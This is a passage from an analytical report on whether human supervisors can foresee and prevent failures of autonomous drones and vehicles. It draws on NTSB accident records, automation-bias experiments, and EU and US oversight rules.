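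The work on critical slowing down weakens this reply somewhat. The method detected flyaways caused by structural vibration and by noisy sensors in gusty wind, although the researchers had chosen most of its settings using drones that failed by spinning. A predictor can therefore catch failures whose causes nobody listed, if the failures build up gradually in a signal it monitors. Sudden failures remain a problem, as do those that appear only in information the drone doesn't have.

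But a person may not catch the failures that the software misses. Suppose a predictor misses 10% of failures and a supervisor working without it misses 40% (both figures are invented). If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of failures get past both. If the supervisor looks at a drone only after a warning, the full 10% that the predictor misses get through. Many of the novices who had warnings worked roughly this way. In Metzger and Parasuraman's study, fewer air traffic controllers spotted a conflict when their aid had failed than when they had worked without one.

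A supervisor can add to an automatic failure predictor only with evidence that the predictor lacks, such as a call from a ground worker who has seen a crane go up, and must keep looking for such evidence even when the software shows no warning. To test whether people do this, an experiment could give half the supervisors a reliable predictor, then present both groups with a failure that the predictor can't detect but a second source of information reveals. If the supervisors with the predictor noticed the failure later than those without it, the predictor would be weakening the protection that supervisors are meant to provide.

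## Accidents and road tests in which a person was watching

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents, wrote a factual report on each. An independent archive reproduces them as NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) for the first drone and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) for the second.

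| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | A ground crew scans the area and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:48:08 | It turns east |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet (46 m) west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:57:30 | It turns east |
| 09:58:04 | It begins to descend from about 200 feet |
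| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, about 160 feet east of the crane |

The crane reached about 197 feet, and the planned route was at about 200. Amazon's crews normally scanned the area twice a day, so the next scan was due around midday.

In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, Michael Healander, whose company helps coordinate drone traffic, says a pilot monitors this type of drone, the MK30, as it flies. The NTSB's reports on Tolleson don't describe the pilot or the pilot's display, but the pilot's lead time would have depended heavily on what the display showed. A map without the crane would have given no sign of trouble before the first impact, while a forward camera might have shown the crane during the 55 seconds the drone flew east. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* gives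 the MK30's top cruising speed as 73 mph (33 m/s). At that speed, if the drone could brake at 5 m/s² and the supervisor and the link together took 3.5 seconds, as in the earlier crane example, the supervisor would have had to spot the crane from about 220 m away.

The second collision was easier to prevent because the first drone's data stopped 7 minutes 22 seconds before the second drone took off. A crane was blocking the route, but at 09:49 the lost signal could also have meant a radio fault or a dead battery, which would not have endangered the next drone. A supervisor didn't need to know the cause to hold the second drone on the ground. If a crash is as bad as 100 unneeded pauses, pausing is worthwhile whenever the next drone has more than about a 1% chance of crashing too. The reports don't show whether anyone supervising the second flight knew that the first had ended.

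Neither factual report gives a probable cause. FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reports that Amazon said its own review had found no problem with the drones or their technology. Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted in FLYING, thought that two crashes into one obstacle indicated "a systemic problem". Amazon's inspections could warn a supervisor before take-off, but they don't help with a crane that goes up just afterwards.

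### What bystanders saw

On 20 November 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone left a package in a back garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan. As it climbed away, it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* quotes the customer, Jim Brennan, on the moment before the impact: "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did."

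If Brennan remembered this correctly, he saw the drone and the wire, projected the drone's path, and anticipated the failure. But he gave this account after the crash, when it is easy to remember a worry as a prediction. News reports don't include people who worried about a wire that the drone then missed, so we can't tell from them how often such worries are false alarms. Brennan also had no way to stop the drone.

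A supervisor with Brennan's view would have needed to act before the climb began. If the wire was 4 m above the drone and the drone climbed at 2 m/s (both figures are invented), the drone would have hit the wire after two seconds. A person would have had longer to look up while the drone was still hovering. Putting the supervisor in the loop, so that the drone waited for approval to climb, would have allowed that time, but approving every climb would take a lot of people at the nearly 6,000 deliveries a day that Amazon reports.

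An MK30 had clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, also while taking off after a delivery. According to FLYING, that drone made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which it scans for a clear spot and lands there. The NTSB did not investigate. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that both the FAA and the NTSB are investigating the Michigan crash, though the NTSB had earlier told reporters that it had not decided whether to. Healander suggested putting more detection equipment on the aircraft.

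A crash in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026 shows how hindsight can make a warning sign seem clearer than it was. A resident was filming an Amazon MK30 delivery drone because she had never seen one working. *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (Ryan) reports her saying that it seemed to move slowly towards an apartment building before pieces fell. Delivery drones often approach buildings slowly, and nothing in her account suggests that this approach looked wrong until the impact, although anyone who knows the outcome will see a drone about to hit a wall.

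### Drones that were wrong about their own height

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones shut down their motors in midair during test flights in Pendleton, Oregon, and crashed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg article based on NTSB documents, reports that faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, caused the software to register the drones as landed. The first drone was at 217 feet (66 m) when its motors shut down, and the second was at 183 feet (56 m) four minutes later.

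According to Bloomberg, the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain. FLYING disputes this because the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Both publications agree that the altitude was wrong.

Ignoring air resistance, a drone falls 66 m in about 3.7 seconds. A supervisor who took 3.5 seconds to notice the fall, decide and send a command would have left the motors 0.2 seconds to restart and stop the drone, so nobody could have saved the first drone by reacting. A supervisor who knew that the software was new might have anticipated this kind of trouble, and could have tested one drone at a time or flown lower, but a flight over an empty test range is meant to find such faults.

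As in Tolleson, the first crash was a warning about the second drone. Drones that run the same software don't fail independently, so two particular flights are more likely to both fail than the one in a million expected if each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. A supervisor who has just watched one drone shut down in mid-air has good reason to land the others, and four minutes may have been enough time to do so.

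In another test at Pendleton, on 21 February 2025, Amazon staged an emergency to test the safe contingent landing, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Employees put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. Then it unexpectedly climbed, began to oscillate and crashed.

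Everyone knew about the cart, so the pilot had reason to anticipate the first collision. The climb was harder to foresee, because the drone was lying still beside the obstacle it had hit and the accident appeared to be over. To expect another, the pilot would have needed to know what the software would do after a landing it hadn't planned. The report doesn't give the times between these events or describe the pilot's commands, so the lead time is unknown. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to keep clear of the obstacle, but its findings also list the pilot's control of the aircraft.

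### Two minutes over Nogales

A supervisor can also fail to understand a warning that appears on the screen in time to act on it. In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, was patrolling the US–Mexico border for US Customs and Border Protection. Its pilot sat in a ground station with two almost identical consoles. On the pilot's console, one lever opened and closed the engine's fuel valve. On the other, the matching lever normally adjusted the camera's iris, but would control the fuel valve if the pilot switched control of the aircraft to that console.

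The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the sequence from recorded data. The pilot's console froze, so he transferred control to the camera console at 03:32:57. That console's lever was in the middle position, which locked the camera's iris but also cut off the fuel. An "engine out" warning appeared four seconds after the transfer. The camera picture disappeared at 03:33:15, and by 03:35:03 the ground station had lost all data. The aircraft crashed at about 03:50 within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

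The pilot therefore had at most about two minutes between the warning and the loss of data to move the lever and restart the engine. He may have had less, because the aircraft's automatic ignition depended on a satellite system that the aircraft switched off to save its battery once the engine stopped.

The lower display should have shown a loss of engine torque and a warning about exhaust temperature. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every warning, and a technician thought it meant that the satellite link had failed. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but didn't know why.

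He then decided to have the ground transmitter shut down so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set course by itself. This would have worked for a different problem, but the aircraft couldn't climb without an engine. An instructor who came in shortly afterwards looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong position, but by then the aircraft had dropped too low for the radio link.

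This was the kind of mode error described earlier, and the pilot's experience made it more likely. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no such lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training had left out the procedures for handing over control. The checklist included matching the levers before switching consoles, but he said he was in a hurry and did not do it.

The pilot could have anticipated the frozen console, because a log in the ground station recorded 16 such freezes since the previous December, and two had happened before that night's take-off. If he had expected another, he could have rehearsed the switch. To foresee that the switch would stop the engine, he also needed to know what the lever did. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who was supposed to be in the room. It listed the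 unresolved freezes as a contributing factor.

Air traffic controllers also wrongly assumed that the aircraft would fly back to its airport, as it had in earlier losses of contact, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007). Nobody had told them that its programmed route was different. Their supervisor expected to hear after about 45 minutes that it had landed, but it was missing for nearly three hours.

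### A pilot who saw the problem and carried on

At a 2024 holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, a falling drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026, and this account relies on FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The pilot knew he had lost control of 43 drones but continued the show. He told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards.

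So he had detected the problem, and his threshold for intervening decided the outcome. His reason makes some sense, because stopping a show causes many drones to move in unplanned ways at once. Whether stopping would have been safer depends on what those drones would have done, which the news account doesn't describe.

The drone that hit the boy flew for less than a minute. It climbed to about 138 feet, hovered briefly and came down, reaching 66 mph (30 m/s). By then there was little a person could do. Two errors were already in place before take-off. The flight area was 59 feet (18 m) out of position, towards the spectators, and the pilot had not updated the geofence. At 30 m/s, a drone covers 18 m in 0.6 seconds. The pilot said later that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference. A supervisor can easily take that time on the ground.

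The company, Sky Elements, accepted the findings. It now requires two certified pilots at every show, an independent check of the settings and larger safety zones. The second pilot may help less than the other two measures, since the work on automation bias found that having a second crew member present did not reduce the bias.

### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Accident reports leave out the flights on which a supervisor foresaw trouble and avoided it, so they can't show how often people succeed. Experiments with cars can measure this because the researchers decide when the automation fails. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor and colleagues, reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in total. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage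 bag.

Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. These crashes happened even though some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and others got reminders during the drive that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

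The researchers attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected and what the car did. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. This differs from complacency, because they were watching. They had level 1 situation awareness but failed at level 3, because they wrongly predicted that the car would deal with the object.

The researchers measured whether people intervened once the obstacle was visible. They did not ask participants beforehand to predict a failure, and some of those who crashed may just have been slow to react. Still, the experiment is the best evidence here that watching closely is not enough to prevent a crash. A drone supervisor who has watched a drone avoid hundreds of obstacles could see a crane on a camera feed and wait for the drone to turn. The researchers recommend automation that either doesn't rely on the driver or makes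 it unmistakably clear that the driver must stay active.

Drivers do better when they know what a coming failure looks like. *Driver Gaze Behaviour* (DeGuzman, 2019) describes a small University of Toronto experiment that trained 16 people to recognise predictable failures of a car's automation. Other failures, such as a mechanical fault, gave no warning. The analysis of where drivers looked began 30 seconds before each failure, so it could detect a response to early signs. Before predictable failures, drivers changed how they monitored the car, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner.

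That comes close to measuring anticipation. The result shows that people who know the signs can use them, but because all 16 drivers had the training, it doesn't show that training caused the improvement. It also helps explain the test-track crashes, because general instructions about a system's limits don't enable a driver to recognize when the car is about to hit a particular object.

### Takeover times and the crash in Tempe

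The 2.72-second average takeover time given earlier measures how quickly drivers respond to a request from the car. It does not cover realising that they have to act, which is the step at which the test-track drivers failed.

A fast reaction matters little if the supervisor isn't looking. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road with a bicycle at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about one second before the car hit her.

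The car was travelling at 40 mph (18 m/s) and was about 100 m from the woman when its software first detected her. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs 23 m to stop from that speed, which leaves a lead time of 4.3 seconds if a person could have seen her as early as the sensors did. That would be enough for a driver who responds in 2.72 seconds, but not for a slow one. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for weak oversight of its operators and inadequate safeguards against complacency.

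The operator in Tempe and the test-track drivers needed different help. A camera that checks whether a person is watching the road could have detected the operator's phone use, but it would not have flagged the 21 drivers who crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

### Remote supervision of robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have moved the human supervisor out of the car. Axios reports that remote agents now monitor the cars in the background, and that some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to have a local driver's licence and retrains them every six months. No regulation sets the qualifications for the job.

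Missy Cummings, one of the researchers behind the four-hour boredom experiment, argues in the article that these companies are repeating the military's early mistakes with drones. She warns that remote agents may get bored when little happens and overwhelmed in an emergency. Poor controls are another danger. In one military case, remote operators shut down an engine when they meant to launch a missile. She thinks mode confusion also contributed to a recent crash of an autonomous shuttle in Orlando.

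Her comparison is strongest for emergencies that affect many vehicles. She cites a power cut in San Francisco as a sign that robotaxis were not well prepared. If 50 cars stopped and asked for help at once, and each request took an agent two minutes, five agents would need 20 minutes to answer them all (these figures are invented). Passengers can usually sit in a stationary car for that long, but a car blocking a fire engine has to be moved sooner.

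When a moving car makes an error it doesn't detect, the remote agent is in much the same position as the drone supervisor. The agent has to notice the error without being alerted and get a command to the car in time. Cummings reasons from military experience, and the article has no figures on how often remote agents catch such errors.

### When the drone results carry over

The first condition is that a person has time to act, and speed alone is a poor guide to this. The Predator B was much heavier and faster than an MK30, but it was at about 15,000 feet, and its pilot had up to two minutes. Supervisors of the hovering drones at Pendleton had less than four seconds. Results from a slow ground robot apply to a drone only if the drone has similar room to recover.

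The second is whether the failure has visible precursors. A driver who learns to look ahead for faded lane markings may be able to do the same in another car, but that skill doesn't help with a motor that stops without warning or a false altitude reading that looks normal. An experiment that gives people clear early signs will therefore overstate how well they would anticipate failures that have none, whatever machine they supervise.

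The third is whether the action can be undone, which changes the lead time. For a drone falling towards a road, the lead time ends before the impact. If a software agent deletes a file and the system keeps backups for 30 days, a supervisor has 30 days to notice the deletion and restore the file, so nobody needs to have foreseen the mistake. If the agent sends a payment that the bank can't recall, the supervisor has to stop it before it goes out, perhaps within a fraction of a second.

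Pausing is also safer for some systems than for others. A software agent can usually wait for approval without harm, and a robotaxi can often stop at the side of the road. A drone that holds its position keeps using its battery. Requiring a person to approve risky steps can therefore work well for an agent that sends payments but be impractical for a drone in fast flight.

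## Does a human supervisor make an autonomous drone safe?

A drone in fast flight can't wait for a person to approve each risky step, so companies usually put the supervisor on the loop and count on them to intervene. The argument that this makes the drone safer has four premises:

1. The supervisor will foresee the failure, or at least notice it.
2. The supervisor will understand it.
3. The supervisor will have enough time and a command that works.
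4. The supervisor will choose a better action than the automation would have taken.

The conclusion is that supervision reduces harm. Each premise is true of some failures, but the supervisor has to succeed at every step to save the drone. If a supervisor succeeded at each of the four steps 80% of the time (an invented figure), given success at the earlier steps, they would save 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of failing drones.

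### Noticing and understanding

Experiments have not yet shown that drone supervisors can foresee failures. People also become worse at noticing failures when they monitor for long periods or when the automation is consistently reliable.

A defender of supervision can reply that much of the useful foresight happens before take-off. In Tolleson, for example, the first drone's lost signal was reason enough to keep the second on the ground. This supports having a person decide whether a flight should start, but it is a much weaker reason to rely on that person once the drone is in the air. A company could instead use software to detect problems, but safety would then depend on how often the software is right and whether supervisors still believe it after many false warnings.

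A supervisor can also notice a problem and still fail to prevent a crash. The Nogales pilot saw his aircraft losing height but chose a remedy for a different problem, and 21 drivers on a test track hit an obstacle they were looking at. A supervisor needs to understand less about a failure if a command works whatever the cause. Someone who sees a drone heading for a crane can press Hold without knowing why its sensors missed the crane. But few commands work for every cause. Hold makes matters worse for a drone that is running out of charge, and Emergency Land may put a healthy drone down in a road. Designers can reduce how much a supervisor has to understand, but only by checking each command against the failures likely to prompt its use.

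### Time and a working command

Some failures, such as the motor shutdowns at Pendleton, leave even the best-trained supervisor no time to intervene. A command can also have the wrong effect, as the kill switch sometimes did in the Notre Dame tests.

For obstacles, though, the operator can choose how much time the supervisor gets. In the crane example, a sign that appeared at 60 m came one second too late for a drone flying at 15 m/s. The fastest speed *v* at which the supervisor could still stop the drone is given by

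*v* × (response time + link delay) + *v*² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 60 m

If the supervisor responds in 3 seconds, the link delay is 0.5 seconds and the drone brakes at 5 m/s², the drone can fly at up to 12.6 m/s and still stop in time, so a modest reduction in speed would be enough. If the supervisor takes 9 seconds, the median for NASA's pilots with the better display, the limit falls to 5.9 m/s. A 3 km flight would then take more than eight minutes instead of just over three. A delivery company might well refuse to fly that slowly, though a company inspecting a building might not mind. Flying more slowly would not help a supervisor whose drone has lost its motors.

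### Choosing better than the automation

A supervisor who understands the problem and has time may still choose badly. In the tunnel experiment, the novices' interventions did no better overall than leaving the robot alone. The best argument for a supervisor is that a person may have information the software lacks, such as that a park is full of children.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how well people choose. Their 274 online participants watched ten drone videos in a task like the one in *Give Me a Choice*, and a sound announced each critical situation. Ten seconds after the sound, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

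The experiment therefore measured choice, not detection or foresight. It also gave people more time than many real failures would.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could choose from all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI system greyed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. The researchers made this system perfectly accurate, so it always left a correct action available in the first nine videos. People with one available action chose correctly more often, and faster, than everyone else. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the other three groups.

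The design almost guaranteed that the one-action group would succeed, since anyone who pressed the only available button got the right answer. Software that carried out the action by itself would have done at least as well. More surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six, even though a random guess would be right half the time with two actions and a sixth of the time with six. This is probably because the system removed the least suitable actions first, and few people would have chosen those anyway.

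In this task, people did not improve on accurate software. This is some evidence against the premise that supervisors choose better, but it doesn't refute that premise. Most participants probably had little experience with drones, and because the software never removed a correct action, they had no chance to show they could correct its mistakes.

Every action in the tenth video led to a crash, so all participants experienced one. They then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale. Those with only one action felt less responsible than the other groups, and reported knowing less about the situation and having less influence on the outcome. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper's abstract also reports no change between groups in the AI system's responsibility, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with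 one action and six.

Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, and people with one button had good reason to feel less responsible. Their only alternative was to reject the action, which would not have saved the drone. People with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which make supervisors feel responsible without giving them a real decision.

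### When supervision adds harm

Even if the premises hold often enough for a supervisor to save 41% of failing drones, supervision could still increase the number of crashes, because the argument does not account for interventions on healthy flights. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 flights fail and the supervisor saves 41 of those drones. If the supervisor also intervenes on 1% of the healthy flights, and 1 in 100 of those 999 interventions causes a crash, supervision causes about 10 crashes and the net saving is about 31 drones. If the supervisor intervenes on 5% of healthy flights, those interventions cause about 50 crashes, more than the supervisor prevents.

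The company may also take more risks because someone is watching. In the example, the supervisor fails to prevent a crash in 59% of failures. If the company relaxed its testing and failures rose from 100 to 170, about 100 drones would crash even without any harmful interventions. That is as many as with the original testing and no supervisor.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three levels of successful oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person intervenes on errors and otherwise leaves the system alone, well enough that the two together do better than either would separately.

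A supervisor who responds well to alarms has shown only that they can manage a handover. To make a drone safer when its software raises no alarm, they also need to detect errors themselves, and avoid interrupting healthy flights so often that they do as much harm as good.

### Responsibility, lawful judgement and consent

A drone may need a human supervisor for reasons other than safety. People may want someone to be accountable for a flight. The law may require human judgement for some decisions, such as whether an attack would do disproportionate harm to civilians. Residents may accept drones overhead only if they know a person is in charge.

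These reasons can justify a supervisor who prevents no crashes, but the supervisor must then meet a different standard. Someone who approves a route and decides to launch can answer for those decisions even if they can't intervene in the last two seconds before a crash. A person making a legal judgement needs the relevant facts and enough time to weigh them before the drone acts. Public consent depends on honesty about what the supervisor can do. If a company reassures residents that a pilot is watching each drone, but the pilot has only eight seconds per drone in an hour, the residents have agreed to supervision they aren't getting.

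When an automated system fails, people can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator can similarly protect the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control. Her main cases are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

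Blaming a supervisor for failing to save the first Pendleton drone would fit her description, because nobody could have reacted in time. The Tempe crash is a harder case, because investigators faulted both Uber and the operator, who was looking at a phone. Blaming the operator alone would have protected Uber, which gave her a job people do badly. The Orlando pilot had more control than either of them, since he did not update the geofence before take-off and later decided to continue the show.

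### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. The definitions below follow the summary in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar et al., 2025). The drone examples are this report's own.

| Condition | What it requires | How a drone supervisor could lack it |
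|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the system and the consequences of intervening | The Nogales pilot didn't realise that a lever had cut off the fuel |
| Causal power | Being able to change what the system does | A pilot selects a mode in which the drone no longer responds to the radio controller |
| Self-control | Being in charge of one's own actions | A supervisor is exhausted, drunk or acting under a threat |
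| Fitting intentions | Being motivated to do the job for the right reasons | Poor working conditions wear down a supervisor's motivation |

Epistemic access and causal power also matter for blame. Faas and colleagues note that philosophers usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if the person helped cause it and understood enough about the situation. A company that wants its supervisors to be responsible for crashes therefore has to give them the information and commands they need to prevent crashes.

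Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee success. A rested, willing supervisor with good displays and a working Land command may be looking at another drone when the failure begins. Having enough time to intervene isn't one of the four conditions, although it could count as part of causal power, since a command that arrives too late has no effect.

### What the rules ask

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate.

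These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of what people use them for, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 14 won't apply directly to most delivery drones on either date. For drones that EU aviation law regulates as products, the European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. A drone's software could still come under Article 14 because of its use, for example if police used it to identify people in a crowd by their faces.

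In the United States, Part 108, the rule on flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), was still a proposal in early December 2026. AVweb reports that the government's regulatory review office had been examining the final version since 10 July. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final rule would be very close to what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Until the rule takes effect, companies depend on permissions such as the UPS exemption. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the industry association AUVSI, calls these a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions".

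The proposal divides the supervisor's job between an operations supervisor and flight coordinators. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, these roles would apply to operators that need a certificate because of the size, weight or speed of their drones, or the size of their fleets. The operations supervisor would have to make sure staff had the right training. The flight coordinators would intervene if necessary, so they would need to foresee or notice a failure. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. The FAA would decide case by case whether to approve plans to fly several drones at once.

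In the preamble to its proposal, the FAA argues that pilot certificates are unnecessary partly because the industry increasingly relies on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight" (quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained*, 2025). But the coordinator must still intervene when the technology fails. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice suggests that coordinators may need more training than pilots who fly every day.

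The FAA proposes to put the company in charge of that training. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls this a corporate responsibility model because the company, rather than any individual, would be mainly responsible for safety. This partly addresses Elish's concern, since the company chooses the drones, the routes and the number of coordinators, and so has more control over most failures than a coordinator does.

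DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups objected to the plan's simplified controls, which they warned would in effect rule out traditional piloting because coordinators would send high-level commands instead. Removing manual control would prevent mistakes like the misplaced throttle that sent a Notre Dame drone to 734 feet, but it would also leave a coordinator with no last resort when no standard command fits the problem.

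For armed drones, the main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. A weapon counts as "operator-supervised" if its design lets an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon has malfunctioned. Unlike Article 14, this definition explicitly makes timing part of supervision.

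### Which rules require proof

The directive comes closest to requiring evidence that a supervisor can succeed. The military must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. Many of these weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. But the directive sets no minimum share of malfunctions that operators must stop in a test. It also exempts some supervised weapons from the senior review, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, even though such attacks leave a supervisor very little time.

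Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, but it doesn't require a trial in which they have to catch failures. Gaube and colleagues point out that compliance is hard to test because the legal requirement is difficult to turn into measurable criteria.

The Department of Transportation describes the Part 108 proposal as "performance-based". DLA Piper lists an approved training programme and validation testing among the duties of certificated operators, but neither its summary nor the FAA's fact sheet mentions a test of how often flight coordinators catch failures in time. Operators would have to report unplanned landings, losses of control, and malfunctions that took a drone into an unauthorised area. Those reports could show the FAA how often these incidents happen, but to judge the coordinators it would also need to know when each warning sign appeared and when someone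 acted.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) criticizes this gap between requiring supervision and requiring proof that it works. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and help governments and their suppliers avoid blame for flawed algorithms. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and support any plan for human oversight with evidence that it works. The public would review the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

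Green was writing about algorithms that help governments make decisions, and much of his evidence comes from people who receive advice from software, which is a different job from supervising a drone. A rule that requires supervision can also do some good without proof that supervision works, because a company has to build a stop command and employ someone who is free to use it. But Green's main point applies to drones at least as strongly, since an official who doubts an algorithm's advice can often take a day to check it, while a drone supervisor usually has much less time.

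### Making oversight work

Gaube and colleagues accept many of these criticisms and try to specify what effective oversight would involve. They define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. A company therefore can't show that its oversight is effective just by appointing a supervisor.

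They break the job into five requirements. For monitoring, the right information has to be available in time, and the supervisor has to detect it and then interpret it correctly. For intervening, the supervisor needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a suitable action has to be feasible. A company could use this list to find the weak point in a particular plan. For example, if the supervisor's map doesn't show cranes, training them to watch the map more closely won't help.

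The framework also divides oversight among several people and extends it over longer periods. Real-time overseers deal with events as they happen, systemic overseers look for patterns across many uses and change the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. This division suits drones because some failures that nobody can catch in flight are easy to foresee over weeks. At Nogales, for example, a person reviewing the log of console freezes could have grounded the aircraft long before its last flight.

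Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for hiring showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A drone company that puts two pilots in charge of one show should check for the same risk. These trials suggest that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm, and none involved a drone supervisor.

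Measuring harm directly would take a long time because crashes are rare. Suppose 10 in every million flights crash without a supervisor and 5 in every million crash with one. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 4.7 million flights of each kind. The trial would take more than four years at 6,000 flights a day, which is roughly Amazon's reported number of deliveries, and the company would have to leave half the flights unsupervised.

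A simulator could provide useful evidence much sooner. If supervisors caught 80 of 100 staged failures in time, their true success rate under those conditions would probably lie between 71% and 87%. The failures would have to be rare and unannounced, since people who expect trouble watch more closely. With one failure in each two-hour session, the test would take 200 hours. Pausing the simulation to ask supervisors what they expect to happen, as suggested earlier, would also measure foresight.
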